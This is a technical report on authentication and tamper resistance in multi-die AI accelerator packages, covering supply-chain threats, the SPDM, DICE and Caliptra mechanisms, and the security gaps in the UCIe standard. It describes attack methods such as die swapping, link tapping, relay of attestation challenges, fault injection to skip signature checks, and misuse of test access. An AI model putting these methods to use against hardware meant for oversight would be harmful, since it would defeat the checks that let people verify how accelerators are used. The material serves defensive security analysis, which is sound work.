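# Authentication and Tamper Resistance in Multi-Die Chip Packages

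## What changes when one chip becomes several dies in a package?

For most of the history of computing, a processor was one die, a single piece of silicon inside a package that connected it to a circuit board. The largest processors now have more than one. An AI accelerator, which data centres use to train and run AI models, often holds several dies that work together as one device, with stacks of memory beside them. A chiplet is a die designed to work with others in the same package, and the integrator is the firm that combines the dies.

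Splitting a processor into several dies affects security because someone can replace one die and leave the rest alone. Signals that used to stay inside one die now cross short wires between dies, where a probe might reach them. The root of trust (the component that every other security check assumes is working correctly) may itself be one of the replaceable parts. Authentication here means verifying that each die is the one the integrator meant to use. Tamper resistance means preventing intrusion into the package, or at least detecting it.

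### How a package is built

The substrate, at the bottom of the package, is a small laminated board that spreads the package's connections out to the spacing of the main circuit board. Its wiring is too coarse for the dense connections between neighbouring dies, so many packages have a silicon layer, the interposer, on top of it. The dies sit on the interposer on tiny solder bumps and exchange data through its wires, which form short, dense connections called die-to-die links. A passive interposer contains only wires, while an active one also contains logic, such as network routers and voltage regulators. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) points out that factories typically make active interposers with older, cheaper processes.

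A full interposer has to lie under every die, but lithography machines can print only a limited area in one exposure, called the reticle limit. Packaging firms have therefore turned to silicon bridges, small pieces of silicon that each connect two neighbouring dies. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes AMD's switch to bridges in its newest accelerator, after twelve years of using full interposers.

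That accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, was due to ship in the third quarter of 2026. XPU.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud* (2026) lists eight compute dies, two dies for cache and internal networking, two input/output dies and twelve stacks of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, a technique called hybrid bonding joins four compute dies directly to the top of each cache die. Silicon bridges connect the cache dies to the memory, to the input/output dies and to each other.

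The MI455X has twelve processor dies, but its memory makes the total much higher. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin memory dies stacked on a base logic die. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports 13 dies in one Samsung stack from AMD's previous generation. AMD's white paper on that generation lists eight compute dies, two input/output dies and eight HBM stacks. At 13 dies per stack, that makes 114 dies, not counting the interposer.

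Nvidia splits its processors into fewer, larger dies. Its *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes two compute dies, each about as large as the reticle limit allows. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) also describes eight memory stacks and two input/output chiplets, one for the link to the host processor and one for the links to other accelerators. A two-part metal lid covers all of these and spreads heat, with a stiffener to resist warping. Anyone trying to reach the dies from above must first get past the lid.

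### Why firms split chips

Manufacturing defects are the oldest reason for splitting a chip into several dies. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is $Y = e^{-AD}$, where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. If $D$ is 0.1 per square centimetre, an illustrative value, a die of eight square centimetres is good 45% of the time and a die of one square centimetre 90% of the time. But eight small dies picked at random would all be good with probability $(e^{-0.1})^8$, which is also 45%. Splitting helps only because the factory can test the small dies first and assemble the ones that work.

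The split also lets a firm use the newest and most expensive process only where it helps. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), makes AMD's compute dies on its 2-nanometre process, while AMD keeps the cache and input/output dies on an older one. But splitting the chip also means that a package can fail because of a bad bond between dies. ServeTheHome describes AMD's strategy as a bet that it will lose less to bad bonds than it would have to bad large dies.

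Both reasons favor making and testing dies separately and combining them late in production. Single-die chips also travelled from the factory to the packaging house as bare dies, but a multi-die package can contain a mix of right and wrong parts, such as eleven genuine dies and one that is not.

### From design to data centre

Designers rarely write all of a die's design code themselves, and license some circuit blocks from specialist vendors. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) considers a rogue employee at such a vendor, whose malicious addition to a block would reach every chiplet firm that licenses it. A rogue employee at the chiplet firm itself could give the customer clean design code but deliver a die that does not match it.

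The foundry then turns the design into wafers. It holds the complete layout, so it could add circuitry or run extra wafers and sell the surplus dies. *Designing Secure Interconnects for Modern Microelectronics* (2023) lists both risks and counts interposer makers among the untrusted parties. Even if every die in a package is genuine, the interposer may contain unauthorized wiring.

Testing comes next and separates good dies from bad. A dishonest test site could let rejected dies back onto the market. It also has the finished silicon and knows how to exercise it, and *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) names test and recycling facilities as the likely adversaries for reverse engineering, the recovery of a design from the product. If the factory writes secret keys into the dies at this stage, security depends as much on the people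 who run the equipment as on the equipment itself.

The packaging house assembles the dies, memory and interposer. Someone there could substitute a die before bonding, and the lid would then hide the substitution from ordinary inspection. The integrator supervises this work and is usually the party that other firms trust. *AuthenTree* (2025), which proposes distributing trust across the package, treats the integrator as untrusted too, arguing that an integrator could clone or misuse the data that authenticates the dies.

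The finished accelerator goes into a server in a data centre, where its owner keeps it for years. During that time, administrators load new firmware, the low-level code that a device runs when it starts, and technicians replace failed boards. A recycler eventually takes the hardware away, and some of its dies may return to the market.

### Nearly all dies still come from one designer

Hardly any existing product combines dies from several firms that do not trust one another, although much of the research on chiplet security assumes such a package. Williams and colleagues, who argue for defences against malicious chiplets and have no reason to play the problem down, write that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in existing multi-die packages and a second vendor manufactures them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play* reports the same, except that accelerator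 firms buy their memory stacks from memory makers. EE Times' *Arm* (2025) reports that Eddie Ramirez of Arm, which designs processor cores, gave a similar account of data-centre chips in June 2025.

The industry wants this to change. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* calls a marketplace of chiplets from many vendors the ultimate goal, but says it will take several years and faces significant technical barriers. Williams and colleagues expect firms to outsource chiplet design widely in the near future. That may be too optimistic, because *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* was already modelling bought-in chiplets in 2020, and six years later the typical accelerator still has one designer.

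Threats from a hostile chiplet vendor therefore still lie partly in the future, but threats from everyone else in the supply chain already exist. Even a package with a single designer passes through a foundry and a packaging house, contains other firms' memory and perhaps their circuit blocks, and ends up with an owner who could tamper with it.

### An example accelerator and five attacks on it

A hypothetical accelerator makes the threats easier to compare. It has two compute dies, one input/output die, eight memory stacks and one security chiplet, all on a passive interposer. Each memory stack has 13 dies, which brings the total to 108. The integrator designs the compute dies and buys the memory, as firms do now. It also buys the input/output die and the security chiplet from two other firms, an arrangement that is still prospective.

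The example's layout is close to Nvidia's Rubin except for the security chiplet, a separate die that holds the root of trust. This chiplet stores secret keys, checks the other dies' firmware at start-up and signs statements about the state of the package. AMD instead places the root of trust on the accelerator itself, according to its white paper on the MI455X. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that most proposals for packages of this kind use a central chiplet for authentication and security management.

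| Attack | When it happens | What is still genuine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a die | Before assembly | Everything except that die |
| Someone sells a reused die as new | Before assembly | Everything, but one die is worn |
| Someone taps the internal wiring | In the field | Every die |
| Someone removes or replaces the security chiplet | In the field | Every die except the security chiplet |
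| Someone replaces the firmware | At any time after manufacture | All the silicon |

Swapping one die for another is the classic form of counterfeiting. The substitute may be a cheaper part with false markings, a clone, or a die with altered circuits. Whoever makes the swap needs only brief access to the loose parts and none to the finished product. A reused die is harder to reject based on its identity, because both the die and its identity are genuine, but it has already spent years in another server and may fail early.

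An attacker who taps the links between the compute dies and the memory can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and so obtain the model itself. The wide spacing of the connections helps the attacker. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* reports that the bumps under a chiplet are 40 to 50 micrometres apart, whereas the finest wires inside a conventional chip are about 0.14 micrometres wide. Wide spacing alone does not make tapping easy, because the attacker must still open a package that draws a great deal of power and keep it running.

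Removing the security chiplet is the attack that a single-die processor rules out, because its root of trust is part of the same die that does the computing. In the example accelerator, an owner might remove the chiplet and try to make the compute dies run without it, or replace it with one that approves everything. Replacing the firmware needs no tools if the checks on it are weak, and it is the only one of the five attacks that someone could carry out from another country.

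A single-designer package with a separate security chiplet is exposed to all five attacks, so none of them depends on a marketplace with many chiplet designers.

### Four attackers

The dishonest supplier wants money and has no interest in what the accelerator computes. It may be a broker in surplus parts, a packaging subcontractor or a foundry that runs extra wafers, and it is most likely to swap or reuse dies. The economics favour the defender somewhat, because the fraud stops paying once passing the buyer's checks costs more than the profit on the die.

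A malicious die designer is in a stronger position because the die is genuine. It has the right keys and markings, so it will pass every identity test, but it also contains a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. From inside the package, it can then do what a tap does, but without physical intrusion. The attacks Williams and colleagues list are snooping on traffic between other dies, forging messages, and altering or diverting them.

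Computer security ordinarily protects the owner, but the owner becomes an adversary when the hardware is meant to limit or verify the owner's own use of it, as with hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI oversight. An owner with a laboratory has lawful possession of the accelerator, unlimited time and, with enough money, several spare units to destroy while learning. Knechtel and colleagues describe the relevant equipment, most of which chip firms use to analyse their own failures: ion beams that cut into a die, optical probes that read its activity, and laser or electromagnetic pulses that disturb it. They note that most if not all physical attacks on AI systems in the literature so far targeted conventional chips, so their expectation that chiplet packages will be equally vulnerable is a forecast.

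A state can fill all of these roles, in turn or at once. It can order a foundry or designer within its borders to cooperate, take a manufacturer's signing keys, and pay for years of laboratory work on a single product. It may also own the data centre. No one can sensibly promise that a package will resist such an attacker, but one can ask how much an attack would cost, how long it would take per accelerator, and whether anyone would notice.

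### The cryptography that the defences use

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For a sound 256-bit function, finding a different input that matches a given fingerprint would take on the order of $2^{256}$ attempts, which is infeasible. The security chiplet can therefore check a large block of firmware by comparing the firmware's fingerprint with a stored value. But hashing uses no secret key, so an attacker who can overwrite the stored value can defeat the check.

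A digital signature adds a secret private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can verify it. The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the verifier already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The maker of the security chiplet could sign a certificate for each unit, and a customer who knows the maker's public key could then check any of them. A valid signature shows only that the signer has the private key, so if someone extracts the key from a die and puts it in a copy, the copy can produce valid signatures too.

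Shared-key encryption is much faster, so it suits bulk traffic. Both ends use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the data, and modern schemes also attach a tag that reveals any alteration in transit. AMD's white paper describes an optional unit that protects traffic between accelerators with the standard algorithm AES-256-GCM. Those links leave the package, and for links inside it, the added delay and power use matter more. The two ends must also first agree on a key without an impostor getting between them, which they usually do with the help of signatures.

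Random challenges prevent an attacker from reusing old answers. If the security chiplet signed only the statement "the firmware is correct", an attacker could record the signed message, replace the firmware, and replay the message whenever anyone asked. The verifier therefore sends a new random number each time and requires a signature over the number and the statement together. A valid signature shows that something holding the key answered just now, but not where it is, so an attacker with one intact accelerator in another room could forward the challenges to it.

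## How does a die prove its identity and its firmware?

When the example accelerator powers on, the security chiplet has to check that the die at the other end of each link is a genuine compute die and that it runs the firmware its designer released. It can check both if the two dies exchange certificates, hashes and random challenges in an agreed order. A common format for this exchange in data-centre hardware is SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, published by DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. Engineers from AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Google and over a dozen other firms contributed to version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM works over many kinds of connection, so its messages could in principle cross a die-to-die link as well as a cable.

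### The exchange between two dies

The security chiplet sends three requests to the compute die, which replies to each: GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS. The security chiplet learns from the replies which version of SPDM both dies support, which functions the compute die offers, and which hash and signature algorithms they share.

The security chiplet then sends GET_DIGESTS and receives a fingerprint of each certificate chain that the compute die stores. If it doesn't already have a copy of the chain, it fetches one with GET_CERTIFICATE. The chain starts with a certificate from the manufacturer and ends with one for the key that the compute die will sign with. The security chiplet checks the first certificate using a manufacturer's public key that the integrator installed in advance, and checks each later certificate using the public key in the one before it. The compute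 die hasn't yet proved its identity, because certificates are public and an impostor could send a copy.

The security chiplet requests proof by sending CHALLENGE, which contains a fresh random number. The compute die replies with CHALLENGE_AUTH, which includes a signature over a hash of the transcript (the messages so far, in order, including the random number). The security chiplet hashes its own copy of the transcript and checks the signature against the result. Signing the whole transcript also protects the opening messages. If an attacker on the link had altered them, perhaps to push both dies towards a weaker algorithm, the two transcripts would differ and the check would fail.

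To check the firmware, the security chiplet sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with another random number and requests a signed reply. The MEASUREMENTS message lists hashes of the die's firmware and settings, and can report whether the die is in a debug mode. The hashes are useful only when compared with known good values, so the designer of the compute die has to publish a list of those values for every release. NVIDIA (2025) describes such a system for its own devices in a guide to attestation and reference measurements. Those devices use the older version 1.1 and support the seven requests above, plus one for collecting a delayed answer.

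A die can conform to SPDM without being able to prove its identity or firmware, because DMTF makes certificates, challenges and measurements optional. DMTF requires only the three opening request-response pairs and some handling of errors and delays. An integrator that wants the optional features has to specify them when it buys the die.

Some silicon in the package cannot authenticate itself. In the example accelerator, the compute dies, the input/output die and the security chiplet could each hold a key, and perhaps the logic die at the base of each memory stack could too. The other 96 memory dies could not realistically sign anything, and the passive interposer has no logic to sign with.

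The security chiplet also needs checking, and the server's management controller or a remote verifier can run the same exchange with it. A careful verifier would supply its own random numbers for the compute dies and ask for their signed replies, because a corrupt security chiplet could forge a summary of those replies but not the dies' signatures.

### A key that changes with the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, a standards body, gives each version of the compute die's firmware a different signing key. This prevents malicious firmware from signing a statement that the approved version is running, which it could do if all the die's firmware could use one permanent key.

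DICE starts from a device secret, a random number that the factory burns into one-time fuses or, in some designs, that the die derives from a PUF. Each stage of start-up mixes the current secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware. The Caliptra 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, does this in two steps. Leaving out some of the inputs, they are:

$$C_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(C_0,\; H(F_1)\,\|\,s\big), \qquad C_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(C_1,\; H(F_2)\big)$$

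Here $C_0$ is a value that the hardware derives from the device secret, $F_1$ is the small first piece of replaceable firmware, and $F_2$ is the main firmware. $H$ is a hash function, $s$ records security settings such as whether debug access is open, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, so nobody without $C_0$ can compute $C_1$.

The boot ROM, start-up code built into the circuit and impossible to rewrite, hashes $F_1$ before running it. It computes $C_1$, derives a key pair from it, and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of $F_1$. It then passes $C_1$ and the new key pair to $F_1$ but blocks access to $C_0$. $F_1$ repeats the procedure for $F_2$, blocking access to $C_1$.

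If an attacker replaces the main firmware with $F_2'$, the hash $H(F_2)$ changes, and so do $C_2$ and the key pair. The malicious firmware cannot compute the genuine version's key because it never receives $C_1$. If it runs, it does receive a valid certificate, but that certificate contains the hash of $F_2'$, which is not on the designer's list. A verifier that checks the signatures but not the hashes would accept the malicious firmware.

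The changing key can also protect stored data. If the die encrypts model weights under a key that depends on $C_2$, altered firmware cannot decrypt them. A legitimate update also changes the key, so the die must re-encrypt its data under the next version's key before it restarts.

Anyone who learns the device secret can compute the key for any firmware and sign a complete false chain. To guard against a thief who copies the secret before delivery, CHIPS Alliance lets the new owner burn additional random bits into the fuses when the part arrives. These bits enter $C_0$, so the thief's copy no longer produces the right keys. This protects the owner against theft in the supply chain, but an outside party that distrusts the owner would have to supervise the registration of the new identity to get the same protection.

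The factory is another weak point. A die gets its first certificate by sending a request to the manufacturer's signing equipment, and CHIPS Alliance warns that someone between the two could replace it with a request for an impostor's key. Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. It can also generate the device secret inside the die, so factory equipment does not have to. But firms may still supply the secret from outside, and the specification leaves the security of factory operations to them.

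### Refusing bad firmware and recording what ran

DICE is a form of measured boot, which records what firmware the die loaded. Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature, and a die can have either kind of boot without the other.

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes a typical design for the company's BlueField network processors. The fuses contain the hash of a public key. At start-up, the boot ROM reads the full key from outside the chip, checks it against that hash, and uses it to verify the first piece of firmware. Each piece then verifies the next before handing over control, and the process stops if a check fails. Caliptra can require two signatures on its firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner, so an attacker would have to steal both signing keys to forge the signatures.

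Measured boot depends on registers that software can add to but not overwrite. When the die loads a piece of firmware with hash $m$, it updates the register $R$ as follows:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H\big(R_{\text{old}}\,\|\,m\big)$$

The final value depends on all the hashes and their order. The die also keeps a log of what it loaded. The log needs no protection because a verifier can recompute the value from it and compare the result with the signed register.

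CHIPS Alliance gives an example of why the history matters. Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart, so one device might go from version A to B to C while another goes straight from A to C. If engineers later discover that B was malicious or flawed, they can't tell which device ran it by comparing only the first and last versions. The register shows which one did, and B could not have erased its entry while it ran.

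| What the attacker does | Result under secure boot | Result under measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| Loads unsigned firmware | The die refuses it | The record contains an unknown hash |
| Loads malicious firmware signed with stolen keys | The die runs it | The record contains an unknown hash |
| Loads an old release with a known flaw | The die runs it, unless rollback protection blocks it | The record contains a hash that the verifier should have withdrawn |
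| Makes the die skip its signature check | The die runs it | The record contains the true hash, unless the attacker also disrupts the recording |

Measured boot catches more, but only if a verifier checks the recorded measurements and can act on them. In the example accelerator, the security chiplet might withhold the key to the model weights after a bad measurement. A compute die that needs nothing from the security chiplet would keep running anyway.

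Neither method detects an attacker who takes over approved firmware while it is running. The hash covers the code as the die loaded it, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in that code.

### Old versions, stolen keys and skipped checks

Old firmware releases are attractive to attackers because they carry valid vendor signatures. Rollback protection gives each release a security version number and keeps an increase-only counter in fuses. Caliptra does not load firmware whose number is lower than the counter, even if the signature is valid.

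The counter blocks a flawed version only after someone raises it. The supply of fuses is also limited. CHIPS Alliance requires each counter to reach at least 64 and expects firms to raise it sparingly. Every release in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* still has security version 0, so the project's own numbering does not yet exclude any of them. Vendors can also permanently disable the protection with a fuse, but the device's measurements show when they have done so.

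A stolen firmware-signing key can be revoked. A Caliptra vendor can register four conventional (not quantum-resistant) keys, and burning a fuse disables a compromised one. This works well for owners who want protection, but an owner who wants to run malicious firmware signed with the stolen key will avoid any update that burns the fuse, and can provide the owner's signature too. An outside verifier then has to rely on the measurements.

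The key that signs device certificates is even more valuable, because a thief or a state that had it could certify any number of impostor dies, and every step of the SPDM exchange would succeed. A verifier could still check each identity against a list of the dies the manufacturer made, unless the attacker also controlled the list.

An attacker with physical access can also bypass the signature check by disturbing the die's power or clock at the right moment, so that the processor jumps past the comparison. Even without such an attack, a Caliptra part would accept anyone's key if it left the factory in the "unprovisioned" state, before being programmed, because Caliptra does not require the vendor's keys to match the fuses in that state. Caliptra's certificates flag both this state and open debug access, and a verifier should reject a part with either.

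### Caliptra in 2026

Caliptra is a free design for a root of trust that chip firms can build into their own dies. Microsoft says it founded Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. The block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, and CHIPS Alliance says it starts up and generates its DICE certificates in under 200 milliseconds. The first generation mainly identified the device and recorded measurements, so the rest of the chip had to handle its own secure boot. Version 2.0 added an optional larger subsystem that also authorises the other firmware on the chip.

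Caliptra 2.1 is the newest release in the project's list. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced it in October 2025, and it includes signatures and key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. Version 2.2 is in development, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October 2026 industry conference. The programme also covers a method for data-centre operators to install their own identity certificates on devices. The Open Compute Project, the data-centre hardware group where Caliptra began, hopes SPDM 1.5 will include this method.

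Evidence of Caliptra's adoption consists of commitments and vendor announcements. The 2.0 specification lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. In September 2026, EE World reported that Rambus, which licenses circuit designs, was shipping a larger root of trust built around an unmodified Caliptra core. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of secret-storage circuits, says its product is already in Caliptra-based chips from ASPEED, a maker of server management controllers. None of these sources gives shipment numbers or shows that a current AI accelerator uses Caliptra to authenticate separate dies within its package.

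Caliptra's design is public, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. Caspia Technologies (2026) ran its analysis software on the design and announced 10 critical findings and more than 50 high-priority ones. These numbers are hard to assess because Caspia sells the software and gave details of only one type of problem, how easily a fault could push a controller into a protected state.

The specification does not cover attacks that open the package or strip layers from the die. It recommends but does not require countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis carried out with the package closed. It favours placing the root of trust in the same die as the functions it protects, because a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate chip on the circuit board by intercepting its wiring. A security chiplet falls between those two arrangements because it also has wires that an attacker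 could intercept, but they are much harder to reach than those on a board.

The same reasoning suggests that dies other than the security chiplet should also have keys. In a tutorial, UCIe (2023), the consortium behind the open standard for die-to-die links, calls for a full root of trust on one main die and a smaller local one on each of the others. If each compute die had a Caliptra block, the security chiplet could check signatures from those dies instead of assuming that the dies are genuine.

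### What a correct answer leaves open

A compute die with a hardware trojan can pass the whole exchange, because a signature proves only possession of a key. The measurements do not expose the trojan either, because they cover firmware and settings, and the die's own hardware takes them. A designer who alters the boot ROM or the hashing circuit can make the die report any value. The exchange therefore shifts trust from the packaging house, which cannot easily fake a key, to the die's designer and foundry, which could put a trojan in a die that holds a valid key.

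A correct answer may also come from an honest die somewhere else, because a dishonest die can forward even random challenges to it and relay its answers. Signing the transcript does not stop this relay attack, because the messages arrive unchanged. Giving each die its own key limits the attack somewhat, since one honest die cannot answer for a hundred others if the verifier expects a hundred different certificates. However, an owner could keep a hundred genuine security chiplets on a test bench to answer challenges while the compute dies run elsewhere without them.

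Timing a signed response does not reliably expose the detour, because the relay adds very little delay compared with computing the signature. A signal in a circuit board travels roughly 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so a relay one metre away adds about 13 nanoseconds to the round trip, plus the delay of its electronics. At Caliptra's clock speed of 400 megahertz, 13 nanoseconds is about five clock cycles, while computing a signature takes many thousands. SPDM's time limits don't help either, because DMTF lets a responder request extra time for cryptographic work. A distance check would need dedicated circuitry that responds much faster.

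The stronger defence is to make all later work depend on the authenticated die. SPDM's KEY_EXCHANGE request lets the two dies agree on a secret during authentication, and a relay that only forwards the messages cannot obtain it. If the dies encrypt all their traffic with keys derived from that secret, the dishonest die can pass the data along but cannot read it or take part in the computation. This works only if the honest die does not leak the keys, which is another reason to measure its firmware. The links must also be able to encrypt all their traffic without slowing the accelerator down.

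## What security does the UCIe standard provide?

Two dies from different firms can run the SPDM exchange only if they agree on how to carry its messages. UCIe, the open standard for die-to-die links, provides a way to carry them but doesn't require dies to authenticate themselves. The only protection it defines is access control, which determines which parts of the package may read or change which registers, the small memory cells that hold a circuit's settings and status.

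The UCIe Consortium's early aims went further. Its tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) lists counterfeit dies, altered firmware, leaked keys, probed links and open debug ports as threats. It calls for the main die to measure the others and for dies to encrypt any secret keys they exchange. But it also calls for extremely small circuits and rules out management protocols that need a processor in every die. These limits conflict with the security aims, because a die that signs statements needs cryptographic circuits and usually a processor to run them.

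### Four versions in three years

UCIe has two sets of wires. The mainband carries data at high speed, while the slower sideband carries set-up and management messages.

| Version | Released | Additions for management and security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2022 | Fault reporting, link tests and sideband access to the neighbouring die's link registers |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | Health monitoring and repair of running links, registers for compliance tests |
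| 2.0 | August 2024 | A management network across the package, access control, a common route for testing and debugging |
| 3.0 | August 2025 | Early firmware download, priority messages, longer sideband wires, emergency shutdown |

UCIe 3.0 appears to be the latest version. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Update* (2025) describes its best-known change, a doubling of the top speed to 64 billion transfers per second on each wire.

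UCIe's error checking is a reliability feature and doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. The sender computes a short checksum from the data, and the receiver requests the data again if the checksum doesn't match. This catches errors caused by electrical noise, but the formula is public and uses no key, so an attacker who alters the data can also compute a matching checksum. Version 1.1 extended this checking to vendors' own "streaming" protocols, according to Synopsys, which sells UCIe circuits.

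### How a message reaches a die with no pins

Some dies have no direct connection to the package's pins. In *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, Debendra Das Sharma, an Intel engineer who chairs the consortium, describes a management network that reaches these dies through their neighbours. Das Sharma adds that engineers cannot plug a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, into a package.

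Each participating die contains management elements, which handle management requests, and a fabric that routes packets between them. One element in the package, the management director, discovers and configures the dies and acts as the root of trust for management. A bridge connects the network to an ordinary external interface, such as PCIe or the slow two-wire SMBus.

Suppose the server's management controller requests a temperature reading from the second compute die in the example accelerator. The request arrives over SMBus at the input/output die, where the bridge passes it into the management network as a packet. *UCIe Manageability* (Mannan, 2026) describes the packet's address as a chiplet ID and an entity ID within that chiplet. The fabric sends the packet to the first compute die, which forwards it to the second, where a management element reads the register and sends back the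 value.

The packets can travel on either set of wires. *Mastering UCIe 2.0* (Dixit and Negi, 2025) explains that on the mainband, each die wraps them in port messages and packs those into the link's ordinary data units. The integrator can also add separate management ports. The smallest needs only four bumps and carries 800 megabits per second in each direction.

The UCIe Memory Access Protocol (UMAP) lets a management controller write to registers in remote dies over the same network, as well as read them. Firms can use it to configure a die, load its firmware or debug it. Whoever controls the director can therefore do the same to any die that accepts its requests.

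### Access control depends on the dies in between

Access control limits which requests a die accepts. A compute die might let the input/output die read its temperature but not change a security setting. Dixit and Negi's test software lets engineers choose which die is the management director and which is the security director, so the two roles can apparently belong to different dies.

According to the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024), "Only access control security is defined in UCIe 2.0." If so, the standard itself gives the second compute die no cryptographic proof of who sent a request. Dies on the route are supposed to forward packets unchanged, but a malicious one could alter a request, drop it, or invent one under another element's address. The permission check could then work as designed but use a false sender address.

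Version 3.0 reduces this exposure by allowing sideband wires up to 100 millimetres long, so the director can connect directly to each die. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* lists better security among the advantages of this star layout. A die that is not on the route cannot tamper with the message. But the longer wires are available only for UCIe-S, the variant for ordinary package substrates. The example accelerator's dies sit on an interposer, so its integrator could not simply extend the existing links.

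A direct wire also leaves the die at each end free to lie, so the two dies still need an exchange such as SPDM.

### A shared test path is a route into every die

Testing a die requires access to its internal state. In scan testing, the most common method, the tester switches the die into a mode that connects its internal storage cells into long chains. It shifts a test pattern in, runs the circuit briefly, and shifts the result out. If the die holds a secret key in those cells, the result may contain the key. The same mechanism can put the die into a state that its firmware would never allow.

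On a single-die processor, the tester reaches these functions through the chip's own pins, but in a multi-die package it may have to go through another die. The UCIe DFx Architecture (UDA), an optional part of version 2.0, gives test, debug and telemetry tools a common route. "DFx" covers design features that make chips easier to test and manage.

Each die that supports UDA has a hub, and the individual test functions are its spokes. One spoke might control the scan chains, another test memory, and a third debug a processor core. A tool first queries the hub for a list of its spokes, with vendor and device numbers so that the tool can load the right driver for each. The hub then routes packets to the spokes. UDA can also send debug signals across several dies and out through PCIe pins to a logic analyser.

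This convenience creates a security problem because an attacker who gains access to the management network can use the hubs to find the test functions in every participating die, without discovering each vendor's private method. Permissions can block the requests, but one mistake in them could expose the most powerful controls in the die. Specialised tools are also becoming standard. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Debug Over UCIe* specifies how a debugger can control a chiplet, for example by halting it, over either the mainband or the sideband.

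Permanently closing test access before delivery would remove much of the danger, but UDA is also meant for debugging and repair in the field, so an integrator that wants to diagnose failures in a customer's data centre has a reason to keep some access open. Attestation can help because a die's signed measurements can show that it is in a debug mode.

Test data also needs protection from the dies it passes through. IEEE 1838, a separate standard for testing stacked and side-by-side dies, joins their test circuits into one network with a serial path. Suzano and colleagues (2024), in *IEEE 1838 compliant scan encryption and integrity for 2.5/3D ICs*, warn that attackers could read or alter messages on this path. Their design encrypts the scan data and checks its integrity. Encryption alone would not stop a malicious die from corrupting a test pattern, which could make a good die fail its test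 or perhaps disturb a security setting.

GATE-SiP, a protocol from the University of Florida and the University of Central Florida, addresses the same threat. It combines authentication with encryption of only part of the test data, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Systems-in-Package*. An integrator could also use such protection only for tests that handle secrets, and the accelerator would not need it during ordinary work.

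### Who supplies the first firmware?

Version 3.0's early firmware download lets dies boot without their own flash memory. The director chiplet first loads replaceable firmware from outside the package and sets up the sideband network. It then sends each die its first replaceable firmware, and the die boots from it. Once running, a die can request further updates over the sideband or the mainband. At 800 megabits per second, sending one megabyte takes about 10 milliseconds, ignoring protocol overhead.

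This leaves the integrator with fewer memory chips to protect, but every die now depends on the director for its first replaceable code. If the receiving die has secure boot and rollback protection, a malicious director can do little more than withhold the firmware.

A die without those checks would run whatever it downloaded. Das Sharma writes that a simple hardware state machine, a fixed circuit that steps through a set sequence, can handle the download, but the description doesn't include a signature check. The integrator therefore has to specify one when it buys the die. In *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, Negi and Dixit list blocking illegal access to the download buffers among the things that designers of version 3.0 chips must verify.

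In the example accelerator, the security chiplet could be the director, and the compute dies would then wait for its firmware at every start. But an owner could replace it with another chiplet that sends the same firmware, and the compute dies would start normally unless they also checked the sender's identity.

### Fast alarms are easy to forge

Priority packets let urgent messages, such as power-down or wake-up notices, interrupt bulk traffic on the sideband. Das Sharma gives an upper limit of 60 nanoseconds for each hop between dies. That is 48 ticks of an 800-megahertz clock: up to 8 to reach a point where the traffic can stop, 8 to signal the switch, and 32 to send the packet.

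The priority packet's 32 bits leave almost no room for security. The event takes 23 bits, the operation code 5 and parity 1, with 3 in reserve. The parity bit reveals a single flipped bit, but a forger can set it correctly. Even if designers used all three reserve bits for a cryptographic tag, an attacker would guess it one time in eight. A die can reasonably respond to a priority packet by slowing down or repeating its checks, but it should not unlock anything in response.

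Emergency shutdown works through a shared wire that any connected die can pull to a low voltage. A die does so when it exceeds its maximum temperature, and the signal cuts the power inside and outside the package. A malicious die could presumably use the same wire to switch off the accelerator at any time. Version 3.0 also lets vendors define their own events for such wires, so an integrator could use one to broadcast a tamper alarm.

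### No security function is mandatory

In Das Sharma's account of version 2.0, the whole management system is optional. A firm that adopts it must provide certain core functions, but a die can conform to UCIe without them.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Management network and access control | Optional since version 2.0 |
| UDA | Optional since version 2.0 |
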